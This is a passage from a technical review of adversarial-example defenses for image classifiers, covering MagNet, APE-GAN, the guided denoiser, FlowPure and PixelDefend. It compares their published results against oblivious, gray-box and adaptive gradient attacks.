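3. The attacker searches for one image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t after every stand-in reformer, and that every stand-in detector accepts.
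4. The attacker submits that image to the real system.

The search extends the Carlini-Wagner objective. Let Rⱼ be the stand-in reformers, Dⱼ the scores of the stand-in detectors and τⱼ their thresholds. As before, Z(x, t) is the logit of class t, and M(x) is the largest logit among the other classes:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max(M(Rⱼ(x′)) − Z(Rⱼ(x′), t), −κ) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first two terms come from the original attack, except that the penalty is now summed over all the reformers and κ is set to 1. The term with d is zero when every detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner found c and d by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They did not tune the number of autoencoders or the other settings.

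| Dataset | System | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No defense | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | No defense | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The distances are averages over the first 1,000 test images, with the wrong class chosen at random. Unlike Meng's attacks, these were targeted, which is harder, and the detectors were switched on. Against MagNet, the attacker had to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner summarize this as an increase of about 30%, which is lower than their figures imply. They did not report the distance a white-box attacker would need, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the secrecy and how much from the autoencoders.

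In the same short paper, Carlini and Wagner also defeat APE-GAN with an ordinary attack on the full system. They advise anyone who claims gray-box security to attack a copy of the actual defense, because a gray-box attacker can do better than transferring examples from an unprotected classifier.

### The L1 attack

The gray-box attack left MagNet's original claim about oblivious attackers standing. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, challenged that as well. They used EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

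minimise c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

After each gradient step, EAD restores the original value of every pixel that has changed by β or less, and reduces all other changes by β. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. With β = 0, EAD becomes the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

Lu and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and attacked the undefended classifier. On MNIST, the best Carlini-Wagner setting got past MagNet 10% of the time and the best EAD setting 90.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52% and 79.8%. EAD's perturbations were larger in L2, at 2.80 against Carlini-Wagner's 1.48 for these settings on MNIST. The reported sizes may be unreliable, because several L1 distances in the same table are smaller than the matching L2 distances, which is impossible under the paper's definitions of the norms.

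*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives MagNet's accuracy at each confidence level, again counting rejections as correct. The EAD columns use β = 0.1.

| Confidence κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
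| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 22.5% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |

Every column shows the dip that Meng described, and it is far deeper under EAD. But the Carlini-Wagner column for CIFAR-10 already conflicts with Meng's report of more than 80% at all confidence levels. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results, even with Meng's help, so some of the failure may be due to their copy. The contrast between 10% and 90% on MNIST does not depend on this, because both attacks were run on the same copy.

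Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's suggestions. On MNIST, adding two Jensen-Shannon detectors cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but raised EAD's best rate to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Training the autoencoders on absolute instead of squared error did not stop EAD either. Hsu and colleagues added another detector, based on an estimate of the mutual information between the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder. At κ = 15 on MNIST, this detector raised accuracy against one version of EAD from 16.2% to 47.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gain never exceeded 3.8 points. The attackers in all of these tests did not know about the detector.

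### Does the comparison with ciphers hold?

Meng treats the choice of autoencoder as a secret key, which protects a system as long as no attack is better than searching through the possible keys. Carlini and Wagner found a better attack on MagNet. They made 32 autoencoders of their own, and an image that fooled the classifier with those nearly always fooled it with the defender's, even though they didn't know which one the defender had picked.

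In a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit is useless, and breaking a message under one key does not help break a message under another. Autoencoders differ from cipher keys in this respect, because two autoencoders trained on the same images for the same task are similar functions. Both must return a clean image almost unchanged, and nothing in their training makes them respond differently to an attack. Choosing among eight autoencoders is like using a key of only three bits, but even a million autoencoders would not help much if one small perturbation could fool most of them.

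Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret stopped the attack Meng tried, which failed more than nine times in ten against an autoencoder it had not targeted, but it did not stop an attacker who had prepared for it. Meng left more varied collections, such as ones that mix autoencoder architectures, to future work. For the analogy to hold, a defender would have to show that no single perturbation works against most of the collection, and testing attacks built on one member at a time cannot show that.

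### MagNet-style autoencoders since 2025

Researchers still use MagNet as a model and a point of comparison, and its original claims still circulate. In their 2025 survey, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe MagNet as effective against black-box and gray-box attacks, and their entry on it mentions neither of the attacks above. In *AutoAdvExBench*, from the same month, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

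Tests of these defenses vary widely. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a small autoencoder in front of a program that locates vehicles in photographs. They attacked the program with Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture made without using the detector's gradients. The noise reduced mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.289 to 0.164. The autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. They acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

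*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reformer for images of text with an extra term that makes the autoencoder's hidden representation keep the same pattern of connected clusters as the data. The paper reuses MagNet's classifiers and its 2017 FGSM budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, and applies the same budgets to PGD. These budgets are small. Under PGD at 0.01, the undefended MNIST classifier still had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.6%, so the defense had almost nothing to correct.

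Kumar and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. An attack using BPDA succeeded on 81.1% of MNIST images, and adding EOT's averaging lowered the success rate to 36.6%. They attribute the drop to their topological constraint, and in their conclusion they list the combined attack among those the defense withstands. But an attacker can choose the stronger attack, so the defense should be judged by the 81.1% success rate.

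Adversarial examples also transfer between reconstruction-based detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors rely on autoencoders reproducing generated images more closely than real photographs. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) made imperceptible changes to generated images that increased their reconstruction error, so the detectors classified them as real. The altered images also fooled other detectors, which Demchenko and colleagues attribute to the principle the detectors share.

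Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) also use a secret key in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. They convert each pixel value to an integer and round it to a neighbouring prime number, with a secret bit for each value deciding whether to round up or down. Their detector then compares the rounded image with the classifier's internal representation of the original. The key has 3,072 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with three for MagNet. They tested the detector against an adaptive attacker who knows the design and optimises over the possible keys without knowing the real one, and it still classified 84% to 90% of inputs correctly. They call this a white-box test, but an attacker who lacks the key is a gray-box attacker, and they do not report what happens when the key leaks.

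Kaul and colleagues also used MagNet's detectors as a baseline on CIFAR-10. Against ten of thirteen attacks, the detectors' accuracy was between 44% and 57%, close to what guessing would achieve on an even mix of clean and attacked images. When the classifier was a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the detectors' F1 scores were 0.01 or 0.02, so they caught almost none of the attacks. These figures don't include the reformer, which might have corrected some of the images the detectors missed.

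*PurSAMERE* (2026), another recent purification method, is tested against two kinds of attacker. The weaker one knows only the classifier. The stronger one also knows the purification process and the random number generator, so it can predict every random choice the defense makes.

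## Can a network be trained to remove adversarial noise?

MagNet's autoencoders train only on clean images. APE-GAN and the high-level representation guided denoiser, both from 2017, train on pairs of clean images and attacked copies. Each network receives the attacked copy and learns to undo the damage, as Gu and Rigazio's first autoencoder had done on MNIST. It can therefore learn regularities in particular attacks as well as in clean images, and should do well against new attacks that resemble those in its training set. Both purifiers corrected most of the attacked images their designers tried, but failed against standard gradient attacks that targeted the purifier and classifier together.

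### APE-GAN

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trains a generative adversarial network whose generator takes an attacked image, instead of the usual random latent code, and outputs a cleaned one. The generator's first layers lower the resolution and its last layers restore it, much as in an autoencoder. The discriminator learns to tell these cleaned images from real clean ones.

The generator G minimises a weighted sum of two losses, where x is the original image and x′ the attacked copy:

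L = 0.7 · MSE(x, G(x′)) + 0.3 · L_adv

The pixel loss keeps the output close to the particular original. The adversarial loss, L_adv, falls as the discriminator becomes more inclined to accept G(x′) as a real clean image, and Shen and colleagues included it to bring the output onto the manifold of clean images. (Their printed loss for the discriminator would reward it for accepting both kinds of image. This must be a misprint, since it contradicts the objective they state earlier.)

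All the attacked images in the training set came from FGSM, at L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues also tested the generator on other attacks, including JSMA, which repeatedly changes the pixels that matter most to the classifier's answer and so alters few pixels by large amounts. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Attack (norm) | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, APE-GAN | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | ImageNet, no defense | ImageNet, APE-GAN |
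|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| FGSM (L-infinity) | 96.3% | 2.8% | 77.8% | 26.4% | 72.9% | 40.1% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 97.1% | 2.2% | 98.3% | 19.2% | 98.4% | 45.9% |
| JSMA (L0) | 97.8% | 38.6% | 94.1% | 38.3% | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 100.0% | 27.0% | 100.0% | 46.9% | 100.0% | 29.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% | 30.5% | 99.7% | 26.1% |
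| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 100.0% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 100.0% | 27.0% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generator did worst against the two L0 attacks, which least resemble FGSM's small change to every pixel. This pattern does not hold on ImageNet, and the results are not strictly comparable because Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for different attacks. The classifier used for the Carlini-Wagner results on CIFAR-10 got 20.2% of clean images wrong.

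APE-GAN also worked less well at larger attack budgets. On MNIST, the error rate under FGSM was 2.8% at the training budget of 0.3 but 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 26.4% at 0.1 to 45.2% at 0.2. An adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 12.2% at 0.1 without a purifier, and putting APE-GAN in front of it raised this to 23.7%.

Shen and colleagues describe their tests as white-box because the attacker knows the classifier completely, but the attacks are oblivious because they don't take the purifier into account. Some were also fragile. Shen and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at κ = 0, the lowest confidence, and had to store the attacked images as floating-point numbers because rounding each value to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file would have seriously degraded them. Success against an attack that rounding can spoil is only weak evidence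 that a purifier works.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack on APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner had not set out to attack APE-GAN in their MagNet paper, but noticed how similar the two defenses were. This attack needed no stand-in models. They took the published implementation and replaced the image in their usual penalty with the generator's output, where t is the chosen wrong class:

f(x′) = max(M(G(x′)) − Z(G(x′), t), 0)

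The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average L2 distance rose from 2.04 for the unprotected classifier to 2.17 (6%). On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.43 to 0.72 (67%). Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.72 changes each colour value by about 3 levels out of 255, so the attack still needed only a small change.

The generator amplified the perturbation in these images, as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder must have done. Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial examples were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the generator's "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away. (Both numbers exceed the average distances above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Faint lines drawn by the attack became darker after reconstruction.

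### Why a small pixel error is not enough

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, worked on ImageNet photographs, where a purifier has far more detail to preserve. They began with an ordinary denoiser that minimises the L1 distance between the cleaned image and the original, and compared two architectures for it. One was a denoising autoencoder with a bottleneck. The other was a U-Net, which adds connections from each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution, so that fine detail can skip the bottleneck. Their U-Net outputs an estimate n(x′) of the adversarial noise, and subtracting this from the input gives the cleaned image:

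D(x′) = x′ − n(x′)

The U-Net restored pixels much better than the autoencoder. Against oblivious attacks with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the U-Net cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, while the autoencoder only cut it to 0.0360. But the U-Net didn't improve classification. The classifier, Inception v3, was 14.4% accurate with no defense, 13.8% accurate on images cleaned by the U-Net, and 36.7% accurate on images cleaned by the autoencoder.

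To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining noise through the classifier. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the clean image x, the relative error at that layer for an altered image x_p is:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

They averaged this over 30 attacked images. After the U-Net denoised the images, the remaining error was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the error from the full attack and much larger than the error from random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

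Removing most of the noise from an image's pixels can still leave a large error inside the classifier. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the relative error grows by 10% in each layer of a 40-layer network, which multiplies it by about 45 overall. A denoiser that cuts the noise to 38% of its original size cancels only ten layers of growth, so the final error is still about 17 times the original. A pixel loss also gives equal weight to all errors of the same size, although the classifier is far more sensitive to some than to others. The remaining noise may be the part that the attacker aimed at the classifier.

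Liao and colleagues explain in their supplement that the pixel denoiser also underestimated the noise. When they subtracted twice its estimate, accuracy at the budget of 16 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.3% to 73.7%. Underestimation therefore explains a large part of the failure, but the corrected denoiser still did worse than denoisers trained with a different loss.

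### The guided loss

Their remedy was to measure the error inside the classifier, where it does the harm. The guided denoiser keeps the U-Net and replaces the pixel loss with:

L = ‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Only the denoiser is trained, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The layer l is the classifier's last convolutional layer in the feature-guided version and its layer of raw class scores in the logit-guided version. Neither version needs labelled images. A third version, guided by class labels, minimises the classifier's ordinary training loss on the denoised image.

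Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, from which they made 210,000 attacked images. They attacked three classifiers, singly or together, with FGSM and with iterative attacks of up to eight steps, at budgets from 1 to 16. They compared the result with *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which uses no purifier and instead trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against several models. The oblivious attacks in the table use Inception v3 itself, alone or with two other classifiers, and the transfer attacks use a network that played no part in training. All figures are accuracies.

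| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| U-Net, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
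| U-Net, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% against oblivious attacks at the larger perturbation budget, with the same architecture and training images. However, these attacks used at most four steps. In a further transfer test, the strongest attack targeted five models at once, with eight steps at ε = 16. Against it, the logit-guided denoiser reached 59.4% accuracy and ensemble adversarial training 59.3%, so the denoiser's advantage disappeared. Liao and colleagues describe the result as a win by a large margin, but that is true only for the FGSM attacks.

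The guided denoiser seems to have learned more about the attacks than about the photographs. Liao and colleagues trained one on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250. Against oblivious attacks with a budget of 16, it raised accuracy on these unseen classes from 15.3% to 65.7%. A denoiser guided by Inception v3 also protected a ResNet classifier almost as well as one guided by the ResNet itself (71.7% accuracy against 72.9%).

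Logit-guided denoising doesn't restore the image either, since its output was further from the original in pixels than the attacked version had been. Liao and colleagues conclude that the network removes some of the adversarial noise and adds a perturbation that helps the classifier, and they call it an "anti-adversarial transformer". This is quite different from projection. A growing pixel distance accompanied failure in APE-GAN but success here, so a defender can't judge from that distance alone whether purification has worked.

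### The 2017 competition

The guided denoiser became well known by winning a contest that Google Brain organised for the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs. Each attack program received images and an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and had to alter the images to fool classifiers without information about those classifiers or the ability to query them. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and passed the results to every defense. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

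Among 107 defenses, the guided denoiser came first with 95.3%, ahead of 92.4% for the runner-up and 77.3% for the best baseline. The winning entry combined four classifiers, two of them already adversarially trained, gave each its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. Its result is therefore partly due to the classifiers and the averaging.

The win is better evidence than the designers' own tests in one respect, because other teams wrote most of the attacks and had an incentive to succeed. It shows that a purifier trained on one collection of attacks can defend against many others that transfer from different models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) accept this as real progress against attackers who have no access to the model in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

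An average over attacks still overstates a defense's robustness, since a real attacker would use the best attack available. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The winning defense scored 11.8% on this measure. The highest score was 53.6%, from a team that had placed 24th. Targeted attacks also raised every defense's average, because they transferred poorly and made up 65 of the 156 submitted attacks.

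The best baseline, an ensemble adversarially trained network, had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the network's creators had published it after the first development round, so other teams could compute its gradients. This may explain the low score, although one of the top five entries also fell to 6.8%.

Transfer attacks kept improving after the contest. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that fooled six models, including the top three defenses, 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that won the contest. One of the six models had no defense, so the average does not show how the guided denoiser did on its own.

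### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

Both APE-GAN's generator and the guided denoiser are ordinary neural networks. They contain no random step and no operation that blocks gradients, unlike some of the projections in other defenses. An attacker can treat the purifier D and the classifier f as one longer network and apply the chain rule:

∇ₓ J(f(D(x)), y) = (∂D/∂x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ J(f(u), y), evaluated at u = D(x)

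For the U-Net, D(x) = x − n(x), so ∂D/∂x = I − ∂n/∂x. The identity matrix I comes from the direct path, where the image bypasses the noise estimate. The classifier's gradient reaches the pixels along this path even where the estimate hardly responds to changes in the input. Training with the guided loss already backpropagates gradients from the classifier into the denoiser, and the attacker only has to continue backpropagation to the image.

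Uesato and colleagues tried this in February 2018. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to only 2 out of 255, their copy of the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy against attacks transferred from the unprotected model, but PGD on the combined network reduced it to 0%. They point out that transferred attacks can miss a defended model's weaknesses, even if it has many, because the attacks are optimized only against the unprotected model.

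Two months later, Athalye and Carlini repeated the result in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), using the code and trained models that Liao's team had released. They attacked the denoiser and classifier together with unmodified PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a quarter of the largest budget in the original tests. Accuracy fell to 0%, and when they chose a wrong class in advance, the attack made the classifier predict it every time.

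Whether this matters depends on the attacker one expects. Liao and colleagues consider white-box attacks unlikely in practice, and concede in a footnote that the attacks they call white-box are oblivious. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defenses failed even against it. Athalye and Carlini also expect a defense that fails against white-box attacks to fail against black-box ones, but they base this on experience and did not test it on the denoiser. The gray-box attack on MagNet makes their expectation plausible, since an attacker could train copies of the denoiser in the same way.

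The original claim is still repeated despite the attacks. In their 2025 survey, Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that the guided denoiser makes a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Trained purifiers since 2025

A more recent design takes up APE-GAN's idea of learning a map from attacked images to clean ones. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, use a continuous normalizing flow, a model that moves an image gradually along a learned velocity field v. Let x₀ be an attacked image, x₁ its clean original, and xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ a point on the straight line between them. Training minimises the average of:

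‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The target x₁ − x₀ is the negative of the adversarial noise, so the network learns much the same quantity as Liao's U-Net. FlowPure purifies an image by following the velocity field from t = 0 to t = 1.

Collaert and colleagues trained one version on PGD examples, one on Carlini-Wagner examples and one on Gaussian noise. They compared these with diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it. DiffPure is the basic method, and ADBM applies the same procedure with a diffusion model fine-tuned on adversarial noise. The adaptive attack was DiffHammer, which computes gradients through a shortened version of the purification process. Because some purifiers are random, the last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right in all ten submissions.

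| Purifier (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Oblivious PGD | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, trained on Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 87.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 13.2% |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| FlowPure, trained on Gaussian noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 21.9% |

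The version trained on PGD examples is the best purifier in the table against an oblivious attacker and does not reduce clean accuracy, but an adaptive attacker defeats it almost completely. This is partly because the two attack-trained versions are deterministic and the other purifiers are not. ADBM and DiffPure are a closer comparison, because both are random and differ mainly in training. ADBM's training adds adversarial noise to improve white-box robustness, but ADBM did worse than DiffPure in this test.

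The performance of attack-trained purifiers still depends on the attack used in training. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the version trained on Carlini-Wagner examples kept 75.5% accuracy against oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 28.7% against PGD. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) similarly criticises purifiers that have to train on the classifier's dataset as slow to train and poor at generalising.

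Contrary to Athalye and Carlini, Collaert and colleagues argue that research should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier, since many people now deploy classifiers with public parameters and attackers often have little chance to probe the full system. Attack-trained purifiers are attractive under that assumption. But they also say that no purifier they tested gives meaningful protection once the attacker has full gradient access, and that adversarial training remains more effective in that setting.

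*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that a non-diffusion purifier trained with a purification loss preserves accuracy better than diffusion purifiers when images differ slightly from the training data, though the comparison used non-adaptive attacks. *PurSAMERE* instead adapts the classifier to the purifier's normal output. It runs clean training images through the purifier and adds the results, with their original labels, to the classifier's training set. None of the added images comes from an attack.

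Training purifier and classifier together against an adaptive attacker is a different problem. APE-GAN, the guided denoiser and the attack-trained versions of FlowPure learn from perturbations chosen without regard to the purifier. Joint adversarial training would instead look for the worst perturbation of the whole system at every step:

minimise over D and f the average of max J(f(D(x + δ)), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

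Liao and colleagues suggested something close to this as future work, with another network generating new attacks while the denoiser trains. The method would then lose the low training compute they listed as an advantage, as well as the option of leaving the classifier unchanged.

Adversarially training a purifier and classifier together may help, because adversarial training works for classifiers alone. Uesato and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under a gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, which suggests that the network's robustness was not merely due to obscured gradients. A jointly trained purifier and classifier would amount to an adversarially trained network with extra layers at the front. The purifier would therefore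 be justified only if the combination beat an adversarially trained classifier of similar size when each is attacked as a complete system.

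## Does PixelDefend's density model recognise and repair attacked images?

Like MagNet's autoencoders, PixelDefend's generative model trains only on clean images, but it also gives every image an explicit probability. Song and colleagues use this probability to flag unlikely images, and then to find a more likely image nearby for the classifier to label, a step called purification. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that one model therefore serves as both detector and reformer, which are separate in MagNet. The attacks that Song and colleagues tried lowered the probability, and purification restored much of the classifier's accuracy. Later research found that the probability depends mostly on how simple an image is, so a high value is poor evidence that the image is natural.

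### The density model

PixelDefend's density model is a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model from 2016 that processes an image row by row, from left to right. For each colour channel of each pixel, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The probability of a CIFAR-10 image is therefore a product of 3,072 factors.

The product is far too small to read easily, so Song and colleagues convert it to bits per dimension (BPD). For an image of I by J pixels with K colour channels:

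BPD(X) = −log₂ p(X) / (I · J · K)

A lower figure means a more probable image. The figure is the average number of bits that an ideal lossless compressor based on the model would need for each number in the image. Giving all 256 possible values equal probability would take 8 bits. The CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0, or 9,216 bits per image. An increase of 0.1 makes an image about 10⁹² times less probable. Song and colleagues write that adversarial images are typically several orders of magnitude less likely than clean ones, but this can be a tiny difference in bits per dimension, since a factor of 1,000 adds only about 0.003.

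### A test for unlikely images

To decide whether an image is unusually improbable, Song and colleagues rank it against the training set. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the input, its p-value is:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If the input comes from the same distribution as the training images, and all N + 1 images are sorted by probability, lowest first, the input is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places. The chance that it lands in one of the first T + 1 places is therefore (T + 1)/(N + 1), which is the formula for the p-value. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if 499 of them have a probability no higher than the input's, p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. A detector that rejects every image with a p-value of 0.01 or less would wrongly reject about one clean image in a hundred.

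The symmetry is not exact, because the PixelCNN was trained on the N images and may give them higher probabilities than new ones. Song and colleagues checked this with clean test images and found that the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, close to what exact symmetry would produce.

The attacks targeted a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks. The test worked especially well on FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples were also clearly uneven.

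One limit that Song and colleagues acknowledge is that mostly harmless random noise also produces very low p-values, so a low p-value does not necessarily indicate an attack. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that a better model would not change this. Their noise adds a random whole number from −8 to 8 to each value, and choosing among these 17 numbers adds log₂ 17, or about 4.09, bits. Ignoring values cut off at 0 or 255, no model can average fewer than 4.09 bits per dimension on such images, whereas clean images average 3.0.

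The other limit is that perturbations are fairly easy to detect with the PixelCNN when they lower an image's probability, but harder when they raise it. The p-value has the same weakness, because an input more probable than every training image gets p = 1, the least suspicious value possible. None of the attacks in these tests was designed to keep the probability high.

### Purifying one value at a time

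Purification looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input:

maximise p(X\*) subject to ‖X\* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The defender sets the limit ε_defend above the expected attack budget. Song and colleagues used 16 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on Fashion-MNIST. An exact search is infeasible because, with a limit of 16, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 33 candidate values.

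Song and colleagues first tried to make attacked images more probable with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method for problems with limits on each variable. They attacked ten CIFAR-10 images with FGSM and ran the method from 100 random starting points for each. Most runs failed, and some made the image less probable. They attribute this to the PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape, in which the slope at one point is a poor guide to where more probable images lie.

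PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy procedure, which settles one number at a time and never goes back:

1. Copy the input X to X\*, and start with the first colour channel of the top-left pixel.
2. Work out the allowed range, which is the original value plus or minus ε_defend, cut off at 0 and 255. With a limit of 16, a value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116, and a value of 250 anything from 234 to 255.
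3. Have the PixelCNN compute the 256 probabilities for this position, given the values already settled.
4. Write the most probable value within the range into X\*, even if a value outside the range has a higher probability.
5. Move to the next channel, then to the next pixel, and continue to the end of the last row.

PixelDefend's greedy procedure does not always find the most probable image within the limit. For example, suppose the first pixel of a two-pixel image can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the most probable value for the second pixel has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The procedure picks A and ends with an image of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the input had already been the B image, purification would have replaced it with a less probable one.

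Song and colleagues' measurements show that the procedure also falls short of an exact search in practice. It made the FGSM images more probable, but still less probable than the clean images. An exact search would have found images at least as probable as the clean originals, because each original was within 8 of its attacked copy and the search limit was 16. Even so, purified DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples were barely distinguishable from normal images by their p-values.

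The procedure is also slow, because its steps must run one after another. With intermediate results stored instead of recomputed, PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics processor, so the 10,000 test images would take about 46 minutes.

### Leaving probable images alone

Purifying a clean image has no benefit and may change it enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive version, which is meant to purify only low-probability images. Their description reverses this rule by setting ε_defend to zero "if the input image probability is below a threshold value", which would leave suspicious images unchanged and alter natural ones.

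The PixelDefend appendix gives the thresholds in bits per dimension, where lower values mean more probable images. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 3.2, slightly above the clean average of 3.0, so an average clean image passes through unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST the threshold is 1.8 and the average is 2.7, so only unusually probable images pass through unchanged. Song and colleagues chose both thresholds by testing against the attacks, and concede that the adaptive version is therefore no longer independent of the attack.

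### Results against oblivious attacks

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8. "Lowest" is the accuracy under the most effective attack. Feature squeezing is a simpler purification method that reduces the number of colour levels, here to 32, and smooths the image with a median filter.

| System | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
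| ResNet | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, feature squeezing | 84% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training on FGSM | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training on BIM | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| ResNet, PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| VGG (another classifier), PixelDefend | 82% | 62% | 61% | 76% | 79% | 61% |
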